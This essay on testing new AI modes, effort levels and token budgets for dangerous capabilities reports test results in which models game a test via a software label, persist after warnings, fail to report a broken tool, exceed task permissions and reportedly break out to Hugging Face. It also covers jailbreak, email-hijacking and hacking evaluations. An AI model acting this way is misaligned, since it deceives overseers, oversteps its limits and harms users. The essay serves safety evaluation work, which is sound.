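Seven weeks after the GPT-5.4 release, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) broadened the exception made for GPT-5. OpenAI still treats the ordinary model's results as strong proxies for Pro's, but tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting "could materially impact the relevant risks or appropriate safeguards posture". The model no longer has to be near a threshold, and a weaker safeguard is enough to justify a test.

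| Test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Level at which OpenAI would be concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | Below 80% | Below 80% | 81.67% | 80%, the expert baseline |
| Biochemistry | 30.97% | 32.32% | 39.26% | A jump of 30% between models |
| Picking out proteins that bind | 3.46% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50% |
| Designing DNA sequences | 12.82% | 13.82% | 16.5% | 80% |

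The scores below 80% in the first row leave out refusals.

The biochemistry test covers subjects such as protein structure and the products of chemical reactions, which OpenAI considers related to biological risk but not direct contributors to it. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the score by 1.4 points. Turning on the Pro setting raised it by another 6.9, about five times as much. A company that tested every new model but no new settings would have missed most of the change on this test.

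OpenAI had decided in advance that a jump of 30% would call for further investigation. It compares GPT-5.5's 1.35-point gain with that figure, so it evidently means 30 percentage points. Pro's total gain of 8.3 points is far below that limit, but it is a relative increase of 27% over GPT-5.4's score. Under a relative limit of 30%, GPT-5.5 alone would still have been far below the limit, but Pro would have almost reached it.

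The laboratory knowledge result is less dramatic than it looks. The test has 60 questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), so a score of 81.67% corresponds to 49 correct answers, one more than a score of 80%. If each question counts once, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 89%, so the result doesn't establish whether Pro is above or below the expert baseline.

Refusals make the comparison even harder. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65% when OpenAI counted refusals as wrong and 83.8% when it counted them as right, a gap much larger than any plausible effect of the Pro setting. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as High in biology, so crossing the baseline didn't change the safeguards the model needed.

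On protein binding, the Pro setting produced no gain, but the test was poorly suited to detecting one. Each task lists five candidate proteins, exactly one of which binds, but the model isn't told how many do. With that information, random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Scores near zero therefore probably reflect how the models handled the missing information as much as their knowledge of proteins. OpenAI later retired the test, partly because some unfinished versions of GPT-6 Astra had worked out how many proteins bind from a label in the test's software.

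The DNA test has 550 tasks, so the 2.7-point difference between GPT-5.5 and its Pro version could be due to chance. Still, Pro scored 16.5%, higher than two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol (13.7%) and GPT-6 Astra (11.3%). All these scores are far below the level OpenAI considered worrying, which it raised from 80% to 90% in the GPT-5.6 card.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Pro's hacking ability on CVE-Bench, in which a model finds and exploits real flaws in web applications. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro both did slightly better than earlier models. OpenAI didn't run Pro on its capture-the-flag exercises because GPT-5.5 had already scored too close to the maximum for them to show further improvement. Skipping such tests saves money without losing information, but it leaves open whether Pro is better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

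Harder tests of the ordinary model provide some of the missing evidence. In VulnLMP, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 look for flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including browsers, with a scaffold that could pursue many lines of investigation in parallel for days. The model found promising memory errors but never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI concluded that the main obstacle was judgment about which leads to develop and how, rather than the breadth of the search. This supports using proxies, because more parallel attempts mainly widen the search.

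AISI's tests for the same card show that GPT-5.5 performed better with more compute. On expert-level hacking tasks, it succeeded 66.7% of the time with one attempt (give or take about 16 points) and solved 90.5% of tasks at least once in five attempts (give or take about 13 points). As with most models AISI has tested, performance was still rising at the token limits, which were 50 million on short tasks and 100 million on simulated networks.

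The card's tables of disallowed-content results list GPT-5.5 but not Pro. OpenAI thus tested Pro separately mainly for what it could help someone do, and relied mostly on the ordinary version to show when the model would refuse.

### Curves for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

The GPT-5.6 card, published in July 2026, shows how performance changes with reasoning effort instead of giving a single score. OpenAI also estimates what it would cost to produce the biology results through the API, but warns that real costs may vary substantially.

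If OpenAI changes a product's default from medium to high effort, a reader can compare the two levels on these curves. The curves can't show the effect of a level above the highest one tested, or of a mode that combines several attempts. OpenAI also didn't vary effort in every test. When it measured how often models reason about being graded or monitored, it ran most of the evaluations at one effort level.

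The GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026 comes closer to testing the model at its strongest. To decide whether Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI had it attack a browser and an operating system at "Ultra" effort, with web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that work on parts of the task). Human experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but gave no ideas or directions.

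Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI concluded from these and other tests that Astra is its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

This is close to Noam Brown's proposal to test with a lot of compute and a good scaffold. A later mode with the same tools but fewer agents and less time would probably fall within the tested range for hacking. The result comes from only two targets, so it shows what Astra can do at that setting, but not how reliably or how much each additional subagent contributes.

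Some standard benchmarks would be of little use for judging a new Astra setting. On ExploitBench, where models turn known browser flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest effort tested, so higher effort could not raise its score. OpenAI suspects that Astra had seen some of the flaws during training. Astra's best score was 31.5% on a newer version built from flaws disclosed after its knowledge cutoff, so that version could still show an improvement.

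OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, show that a comparison between models can depend on the token budget. On ExploitGym, another test of turning known flaws into attacks, GPT-6 Sol succeeded on 22.1% of tasks and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 30.3%. But GPT-5.6 Sol used substantially more tokens, and GPT-6 Sol did better when the two used similar amounts. OpenAI judged their hacking ability comparable overall. If OpenAI later added a setting that made GPT-6 Sol work for longer, the model might outperform its predecessor, so this judgment would need to be reassessed.

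OpenAI now reports results for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, by the number of attempts an attacker makes. A model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A developer launching a parallel mode can look up the result for a suitable number of attempts, but it would still have to test whether the mode's selector favors harmful answers.

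### A time budget for dots

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that handle email, shopping and other errands. They run on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had assessed earlier that month, but use a new setting that guides how long they work. On launch day, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card with tests of how the setting affects the model's behavior.

In the tests, Astra had a simulated clock, a deadline and a tool for waiting. OpenAI compared the results across several time budgets and against ordinary runs at maximum reasoning.

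| Unwanted behavior | Maximum reasoning | 4 minutes | 30 minutes | 4 hours | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out an action that an automatic reviewer has blocked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Persists after a warning not to | 17.4% | 17.2% | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15.0% |
| Fails to tell the user that its search tool is broken | 1.6% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

More time did not make Astra more likely to ignore a warning. The one-year figure is less informative than the others because Astra had little experience with deadlines that long and spent less simulated time on its tasks. OpenAI notes that the model may therefore look more obedient when it is only doing less.

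Astra failed to report the broken search tool 1.6 to 2.1 times as often with a time budget as at maximum reasoning. OpenAI stresses that these rates remain far below GPT-5.6 Sol's 77.8%. That comparison shows that Astra is more honest than Sol, but judging the new setting requires comparing Astra with and without it. The increase is small and could be noise, and a larger sample could settle the question.

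A different test showed a clearer effect of longer work. Dots received an initial task, several related tasks and a final one, all in the same workspace, and had to work out what each task allowed. With five tasks in between, they went moderately beyond their permission in 8.6% of runs, for example by editing a shared document or carrying information between unrelated tasks. With ten in between, the rate was 19.7%. No run included a severe violation. Some increase is expected because a longer run offers more chances to overstep, but the total still matters to a user who leaves an agent running all day.

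OpenAI also tested whether strangers could hijack dots by email. In 100 runs, each agent received 334 harmless messages and 166 malicious ones, and no attack succeeded. In a second test, an attacking model rewrote its message after each failure, and none of its 2,638 valid attempts succeeded. Human testers did find weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. In response, OpenAI changed its confirmation rules, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it tested.

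The appendix carries over Astra's existing ratings for dangerous capabilities. This is easy to defend in cybersecurity, because Astra was already at the highest level and OpenAI had tested it with long runs and many subagents.

The rating for biology depends more on the assumption that extra time adds little. Astra is rated High, below Critical, and OpenAI uses four tests to check for Critical. Astra came closest on a test of predicting how well variants of a virus shell will package DNA, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol all scored between 0.528 and 0.534 on this test. These similar scores suggest that more working time might not help much either, but only a run with the new setting would confirm this.

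### Google's Deep Think modes

Google ran a full safety evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in 2025 and found that the mode reached the company's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google had also given the model new training, so the result doesn't show how much of the risk came from longer or parallel thinking. A full evaluation was the right response regardless of the cause.

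The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think was partly about timing. Google upgraded the mode on 12 February 2026 without publishing a model card for it, and had not yet published safety results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the new model behind the upgrade.

Google's later card for Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied much of the missing information. Deep Think showed no gain in Google's hacking tests and did worse once Google accounted for cost, so the mode probably added little cyber risk compared with the same weights in ordinary use. But these results weren't available on the day of the upgrade, and they don't show what the mode adds in biology.

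GPT-5.5 Pro's gain in biochemistry doesn't contradict Google's result, because the companies used different models, methods and subjects. For the same reason, a result for one company's mode shouldn't be used to judge another's.

### Anthropic's effort levels and defaults

Anthropic introduced the "xhigh" effort level with Claude Opus 4.7, which needed an assessment anyway because its weights were new. The launch therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic would have tested a new effort level on an existing model.

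Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives some results by effort level, such as those for hard programming tasks and a simulated vending-machine business. These tasks test ordinary skills, and effort may affect dangerous ones differently.

Anthropic temporarily lowered Claude Code's default effort in March 2026 and returned it to high in April. The cut didn't change the most an attacker could get from the model, but the return to high effort changed how the model behaved for people who never touch the setting. A developer can make such a change without new tests if it has already tested the model's behavior and checked the safeguards at both effort levels.

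### What a missing result can mean

OpenAI has chosen its extra tests based on what it expected each setting to change. It checked GPT-5.5 Pro mainly for greater capability and relied on the ordinary model's results for refusals. For dots, it tested behavior and carried over the capability ratings. Both choices are reasonable, but these tests would be unlikely to reveal unexpected effects, such as parallel attempts weakening refusals or a long time budget helping with biology.

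A developer may have run a test even if it published no result. OpenAI left GPT-5.5 Pro's score for laboratory knowledge out of its chart and gave it only in a sentence underneath. The safeguards section of Astra's card summarizes a longer internal report, which includes details that could help attackers. Developers can also have good reasons to skip a test, such as a saturated benchmark. OpenAI skipped the Critical biology tests for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High level.

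How much a reader should infer from silence depends on how often the developer publishes what it tests. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company tested a new mode, and knows that it publishes 60% of such tests. If no result appears, the chance that it ran one falls to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 29%.

If the company publishes 95% of its tests, the chance falls to about 5%. Silence is therefore more informative when a company normally reports these results, but it isn't evidence that the mode is dangerous, because an untested mode may add no capability.

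Published results can also come from the wrong setting. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on its medical tests because it had misconfigured the original runs. It recorded the correction in a dated change log, so anyone who relied on the old scores can see what changed.

The Next Web (2026) reported at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that this model would also have a Pro version, available to paid subscribers. OpenAI's written account of Astra's biology and hacking tests doesn't mention that version. Under the policy OpenAI set out for GPT-5.5, this omission would suggest that it considers Astra's results sufficient for both versions. Astra had already reached the highest level for hacking, so a higher Pro score couldn't raise its level. For biology, readers can see how far Astra is from Critical, but not how much closer the Pro setting would bring it.

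## Choosing a trigger and the size of the new tests

A trigger is a rule for deciding which changes require new tests. A developer should write it before anyone proposes a change, so that a launch date can't influence the decision. Once a change meets the rule, the developer must then choose a token budget and enough tasks to detect a gain that would matter.

### Five possible triggers

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
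|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | Any deliberate change, large or small | Accidental changes, and methods that users invent | Highest, mostly spent on changes that make no difference |
| Any setting above the tested maximum | Higher effort levels, larger token caps, longer windows, more attempts | Better scaffolds, price cuts, and safeguards that weaken within the tested range | Moderate |
| A set rise on a cheap benchmark | Gains from any source, including a new way of choosing answers | Gains in skills the benchmark doesn't cover or is too small to detect | Low for each change |
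| Closeness to a capability threshold | Gains that could change which safeguards the model needs | Changes in behavior, and gains in models already past the threshold | Low for weak models, high for the strongest |
| None, if the developer tested the maximum at release | Everything within the tested range | Any later maximum, scaffold or price cut | High at release, nothing afterwards |

The main problem with testing after every change is time. If a developer changes a setting 40 times a year and a full assessment takes two weeks, the assessments would add up to 80 weeks. The developer would have to shorten them all, including those for the few changes that mattered. The rule also misses changes that nobody decided to make. OpenAI's accidental cut to ChatGPT's thinking time and Anthropic's routing fault would not have triggered new tests, because neither company knew at first that anything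 had changed. Only regular tests of the live product can find such faults.

A rule based on the tested maximum is easier to apply, because it only requires comparing the new setting with the test record. It needs a minimum step, or a rise from 10 million tokens to 10.1 million would trigger new tests. But if the developer measures each rise from the previous setting, a large total increase can go untested. Four increases of 50% may each look too small to test, yet together they multiply a budget by about five. The developer should therefore compare the new setting with the last one it tested.

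An inexpensive benchmark can detect improvements that rule misses, such as a better selector that uses no more tokens, but the result depends heavily on which benchmark is used. GPT-5.5's Pro setting added about 7 points on OpenAI's biochemistry test and nothing on its protein-binding test, so a developer using the second as its trigger would have seen no gain. A short version of the dangerous-capability tests is a better trigger than a general benchmark.

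Closeness to a threshold can be turned into a number. If a model scores S, the threshold is T and each doubling of the token budget adds g points, the model reaches the threshold when its budget grows by a factor of

2^((T − S) / g).

If a model scores 40% with 10 million tokens, the threshold is 50% and each doubling of the token budget adds at most 7 points, the model would need at least 2.7 times the budget to reach the threshold, so any budget above 27 million tokens calls for a new test. For a model that scores 15%, the factor is 32 and the limit is 320 million tokens. Using the highest plausible gain makes the rule err towards testing. OpenAI used closeness to a threshold to decide which tests to repeat on GPT-5 Pro, but dropped this condition for GPT-5.5 Pro.

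As outsiders find new techniques, a test of the strongest configuration at release becomes a weaker reason to skip later tests. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues from Google DeepMind and GovAI, 2026) gives the example of a method for combining a model's attempts that brought Qwen3-4B, a very small model, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort. The paper suggests that developers watch leaderboards, code-sharing sites and social media for such techniques and reassess released models when one appears.

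A sensible policy combines several of these rules. At release, the developer tests the strongest configuration it can build and records the whole capability curve. When a later setting goes beyond that range, or a mode combines attempts in a new way, the developer runs the short test. It runs a full assessment if the short test can't rule out a meaningful gain, or if the gain could take the model past a threshold. A large price cut or a widely shared new technique should start the same process, even though neither changes a setting.

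### Proposals for testing at several budgets

Brown wants evaluators to report performance as a curve against compute instead of a single number. A developer can then read the expected performance at a new token cap from the curve, if the cap is within the tested range and the product uses the same scaffold and allocates tokens in the same way.

Tommaso Cerruti argues in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* that a model can look safe in a limited test and become unsafe when an attacker puts in more effort. Attackers can generate many versions of a prompt, use other models to improve them and put more compute into the most promising ones. Cerruti wants evaluators to estimate the risk at several levels of effort and to state the conditions under which each safety claim holds. "The model can't do this task" might become "the model failed in five attempts of 10 million tokens each,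 without feedback". Anyone raising the token cap could then see that the claim no longer covered the product. The projected risk still depends on guesses about what attackers will try, so it can't replace tests of known attack methods.

Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, proposes three additions to the EU's Code of Practice:

| Reform | What the developer would do | How others would check |
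|---|---|---|
| Declared inference budgets | State the most reasoning a user can request per call | Signed API specifications and logs |
| Tests at the deployed maximum | Run dangerous-capability tests at the highest budget on offer | A benchmark run at several budgets, up to that maximum |
| Logged reasoning | Keep full reasoning records for high-risk uses | Auditors' access on request |

Declaring a budget is easy, but a limit per call doesn't cover most of the tokens an agent can use on a task. AISI's main tests allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per call and up to 30 million tokens per task. A developer could double the limit per task without changing the limit per call. A useful declaration would also cover tokens per task, the number of attempts and the use of subagents.

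Testing at the deployed maximum would replace the Code's general requirement for adequate test-time compute with a specific number. It would not cover users who make repeated attempts or build a better scaffold. An open-weight model also has no deployed maximum, since anyone can run it for as long as they like. Caparelli Piochi proposes that the developer of such a model disclose the information in a model card instead.

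Logged reasoning can help auditors find out whether a run failed for lack of ability or succeeded by cheating, though it doesn't measure capability. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, which the proposal describes as an unsolved problem. Auditors would therefore also have to check the model's actions.

### Cost, delay and the risks of testing

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators are struggling with sharply rising compute costs and that some get far less time with models before release than they used to. Requiring them to test every new setting as well would make both problems worse.

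Automated tests are inexpensive by a large developer's standards. Five runs of each of AISI's short hacking tasks cost about $3,550 with a limit of 50 million tokens. A limit of 400 million could cost up to eight times as much, or about $28,000. A developer can reduce the cost by ending each run as soon as it succeeds and using the highest limit only on tasks that remain unsolved.

Longer tests can also be dangerous. Axios reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own during safety testing. A larger budget gives a model more time to find a way out of its test environment, so evaluators have to check that the environment is isolated before they raise the budget.

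Goemans and colleagues argue that extra inference can put dangerous abilities within reach of more people, even if it doesn't raise the most that anyone can do. This is their reply to another objection, that new settings don't deserve this much attention because the underlying model still limits what any scaffold or budget can achieve. They accept that many of the most impressive results came from the best models available. They also suggest an additional internal review whenever a company deploys a model with extended reasoning.

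### What a plausible misuser could spend

No test can cover an unlimited budget. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework that already calls for something similar, extrapolating from the effort put into testing to the resources of the attackers the framework considers. The review scores that passage 75% and criticizes it for not specifying those resources.

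*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, divides attackers into five groups by how much money they have, using the cost of past attacks in 2026 dollars. The last column below shows how many 50-million-token attempts each group's money would buy at AISI's average of $10 per attempt.

| Money available | Example | Attempts it would buy |
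|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | Stabbing of a British MP in 2010, at most about $75 | Fewer than 100 |
| $1,000–50,000 | Attempted train bombing in Germany in 2006 | 100 to 5,000 |
| $50,000–1 million | The September 11 attacks, about $900,000 | 5,000 to 100,000 |
| $1–10 million | Campaigns by the Conti ransomware group | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Over $10 million | The Aum Shinrikyo cult's sarin program, about $69 million | Over 1 million |

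The examples show what past attacks cost, but they don't show what future attackers would spend on AI. Someone trying to make a pathogen also has to pay for equipment and materials, while a hacker can spend most of the money on running the model. Zhang treats the top group as preliminary because so few cases exist. Even so, nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, which makes that amount a reasonable starting point for a small group.

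Even an attacker with $500 could afford 50 long attempts, so a test that makes one attempt of 2 million tokens per task understates what almost any determined attacker could pay for. Attackers can also spend money on improvements besides longer runs. Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk* found that fairly simple methods, using about $36 of computing time, could raise an agent's success rate on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40%.

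Evaluators can also estimate what an attack is worth to someone who wants money. In AISI's hypothetical example, a larger token budget raises the chance of success from 5% to 30%. If success brings in $100,000, the increase is worth $25,000 on average, while the extra tokens cost about $10. This supports Cerruti's point that a profitable target can justify heavy spending. The calculation doesn't apply to an attacker with political aims, who may spend everything available regardless of the return.

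Time is less likely to be the limit. In the American data that Zhang uses, about three quarters of terrorist plots took more than 20 days to plan, which is enough time for runs that last several days.

To choose a budget, the evaluator first decides which misuser the test represents and how much that person could spend on the model. Dividing that sum by the price per token gives the total number of tokens. The evaluator then tries a few ways of splitting a smaller total between long runs and repeated attempts, and uses the best split for the full test. The evaluator doesn't need to spend the whole sum on every task if the score stops rising much earlier. McFadyen and colleagues recommend keeping the scores at low budgets too, because they show what people with few resources could do.

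A test's token budget goes out of date as prices fall. If $10 buys 50 million tokens today and the price halves in a year, the same $10 will buy 100 million, and a test at 50 million will no longer represent an attacker with $10 to spend. The developer can estimate the effect on a score from the capability curve. Suppose a model scores 52% for $10 per attempt, the threshold is 60% and each doubling of tokens adds 5 points. The model will reach the threshold for the same money after the price has halved 1.6 times, which takes about ten months if it halves every six months. The developer should record the price next to the token budget and set a date for checking it again. METR describes another useful figure, the cost of reaching a fixed score, which shows a fall in price directly.

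### A projection near a threshold

Suppose evaluators choose a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt but have tested a model only up to 10 million. It scored 30% with 2.5 million tokens, 35% with 5 million and 40% with 10 million, a gain of 5 points per doubling. The budget doubles log₂ 5, or about 2.32, times between 10 million and 50 million tokens, so the projected score is

40 + 2.32 × 5 ≈ 52%.

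The score would be 47% if the true gain is 3 points per doubling, and 56% if it is 7 points. A capability threshold of 50% falls within this range, so the developer would have to run the test at 50 million tokens. With a threshold of 70%, the projection would be good evidence that the model was still below it. With a threshold of 45%, the developer could skip the test and strengthen the safeguards straight away.

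The range of 47% to 56% is, if anything, too narrow, because it depends on the 40% score being exact and the gain per doubling staying the same. AISI's hacking results roughly fit that pattern, but METR notes that scores may instead follow a power law, in which each doubling multiplies the score by a constant, or no consistent pattern. A power law through the first and last of the three scores gives about 56% at 50 million tokens, instead of 52%. MIRI found that scores eventually level off, and if that happens early, the model could stay near 40%. The three points are too close together to determine which curve is right.

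Even after running the test, a developer may not know whether the model has reached the threshold. If the model scores 47% at 50 million tokens on 100 tasks, with one run each, the 95% confidence interval is about 37% to 57%. Getting the top of the interval below 50% would take more than 1,000 tasks, which few dangerous-capability tests have. The developer should then treat the threshold as reached, unless other evidence clearly shows that the model is below it.

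### Projecting the effect of more attempts

Projections from a few attempts to many are even less reliable. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method that uses between 1 and 100 attempts per problem to predict success with up to 1,000. It checks the predictions against results from 10,000 attempts per problem.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* shows how much such a prediction depends on its assumptions. It uses public results with 10,000 attempts per problem in mathematics and programming, and works out what 16 attempts could have revealed. The share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and by a factor of more than 2,600 in the worst. With 64 attempts, the uncertainty was much smaller in some cases and almost vanished in one.

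A simple bound needs no assumptions about how difficulty varies. If a share f of tasks remains unsolved after n attempts each, the share unsolved after a larger number of attempts k is between f^(k/n) and f. For example, if 60% remain unsolved after 16 attempts, between 36% and 60% would remain unsolved after 32, and between 0.6% and 60% after 160. Projecting to twice as many attempts is therefore reasonable, but a tenfold increase needs an actual test because the range is almost uninformative. In practice, the limits also have to be wider to allow for error in f.

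The paper allows forecasts but asks evaluators to report them separately from measured results and from bounds like these. Goemans and colleagues also consider forecasting promising for inference, but think developers can't yet rely on it for important safety decisions. For now, a forecast is most useful for deciding which tests to run. It can justify skipping a test only when the whole plausible range is far from a threshold.

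### How many tasks the test needs

GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 31% on OpenAI's biochemistry test, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39%. To detect a difference of that size between two settings, evaluators need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

questions per setting, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. With 31% and 39%, n is about 550. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A difference half as large needs about four times as many questions, or roughly 2,200.

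This formula assumes that each setting gets a separate sample of questions. Giving both settings the same questions usually works better, because differences in question difficulty then affect both alike. For a given gain, the number of questions needed depends on how often the two settings' results differ. If 11% of the questions are solved only with the new setting and 3% only with the old one, the gain is still 8 points, but about 170 questions are enough. If the two settings' results were unrelated, pairing would not reduce the number of questions needed.

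Many dangerous-capability tests are smaller than that. With 100 questions per setting and no pairing, evaluators would detect a true rise from 31% to 39% only about 22% of the time. A trigger that required a statistically significant rise would miss most gains of this size. The developer should instead require a full assessment unless the confidence interval rules out a meaningful gain, as with changes in numerical precision. Under this rule, a smaller short test leads to more full assessments, so the developer has a reason to make the short test large enough.

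### Common errors

Evaluators often mistake a run that ended at a time limit for proof that the model couldn't do the task. Higher effort makes each call slower, so an old time limit can cut off more runs at the new setting and hide its gain. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 90 minutes per call and repeated any run that hit the limit. *Beyond Success Rate* counts runs that exceed its cost cap as failures, which suits a study of value for money but would understate capability in a safety test. Evaluators should report interrupted runs separately. If 40 of 100 runs succeed, 35 fail and 25 run out of time, the success rate without the limit could be from 40% to 65%.

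Counting refusals as failures causes a similar problem. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 tasks at the old setting and solves 40 of the other 80. At the new setting, it refuses 10 and solves 45 of the other 90. The overall score rises from 40% to 45% because the model refuses less often, but it still solves half the tasks it attempts. An evaluator who wants to measure capability should use a version of the model that rarely refuses, then measure refusals separately on the version that users get.

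A model that has almost mastered a test can't improve its score much further, but a small rise may still be important. Going from 90% to 99% adds only 9 points but cuts failures to a tenth. In an attack with ten independent steps that must all succeed, the same improvement on each step would raise the chance of success from 35% to 90%. METR suggests a scale that counts each tenfold cut in the error rate as one unit, which makes such gains visible.

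Developers might also test the new setting's capabilities but assume that its safeguards work as before. OpenAI's *Trading inference time compute for adversarial robustness* (2025) found that longer reasoning often made attacks on its models less successful, but the benefit was not uniform, so the developer has to measure it for each kind of attack. The attacker in these tests should have the same budget as the one in the capability tests. If each version of a harmful prompt independently has a 0.1% chance of getting past the safeguards, an evaluator who tries 50 versions will probably see no failure, but an attacker who tries 1,000 has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works.
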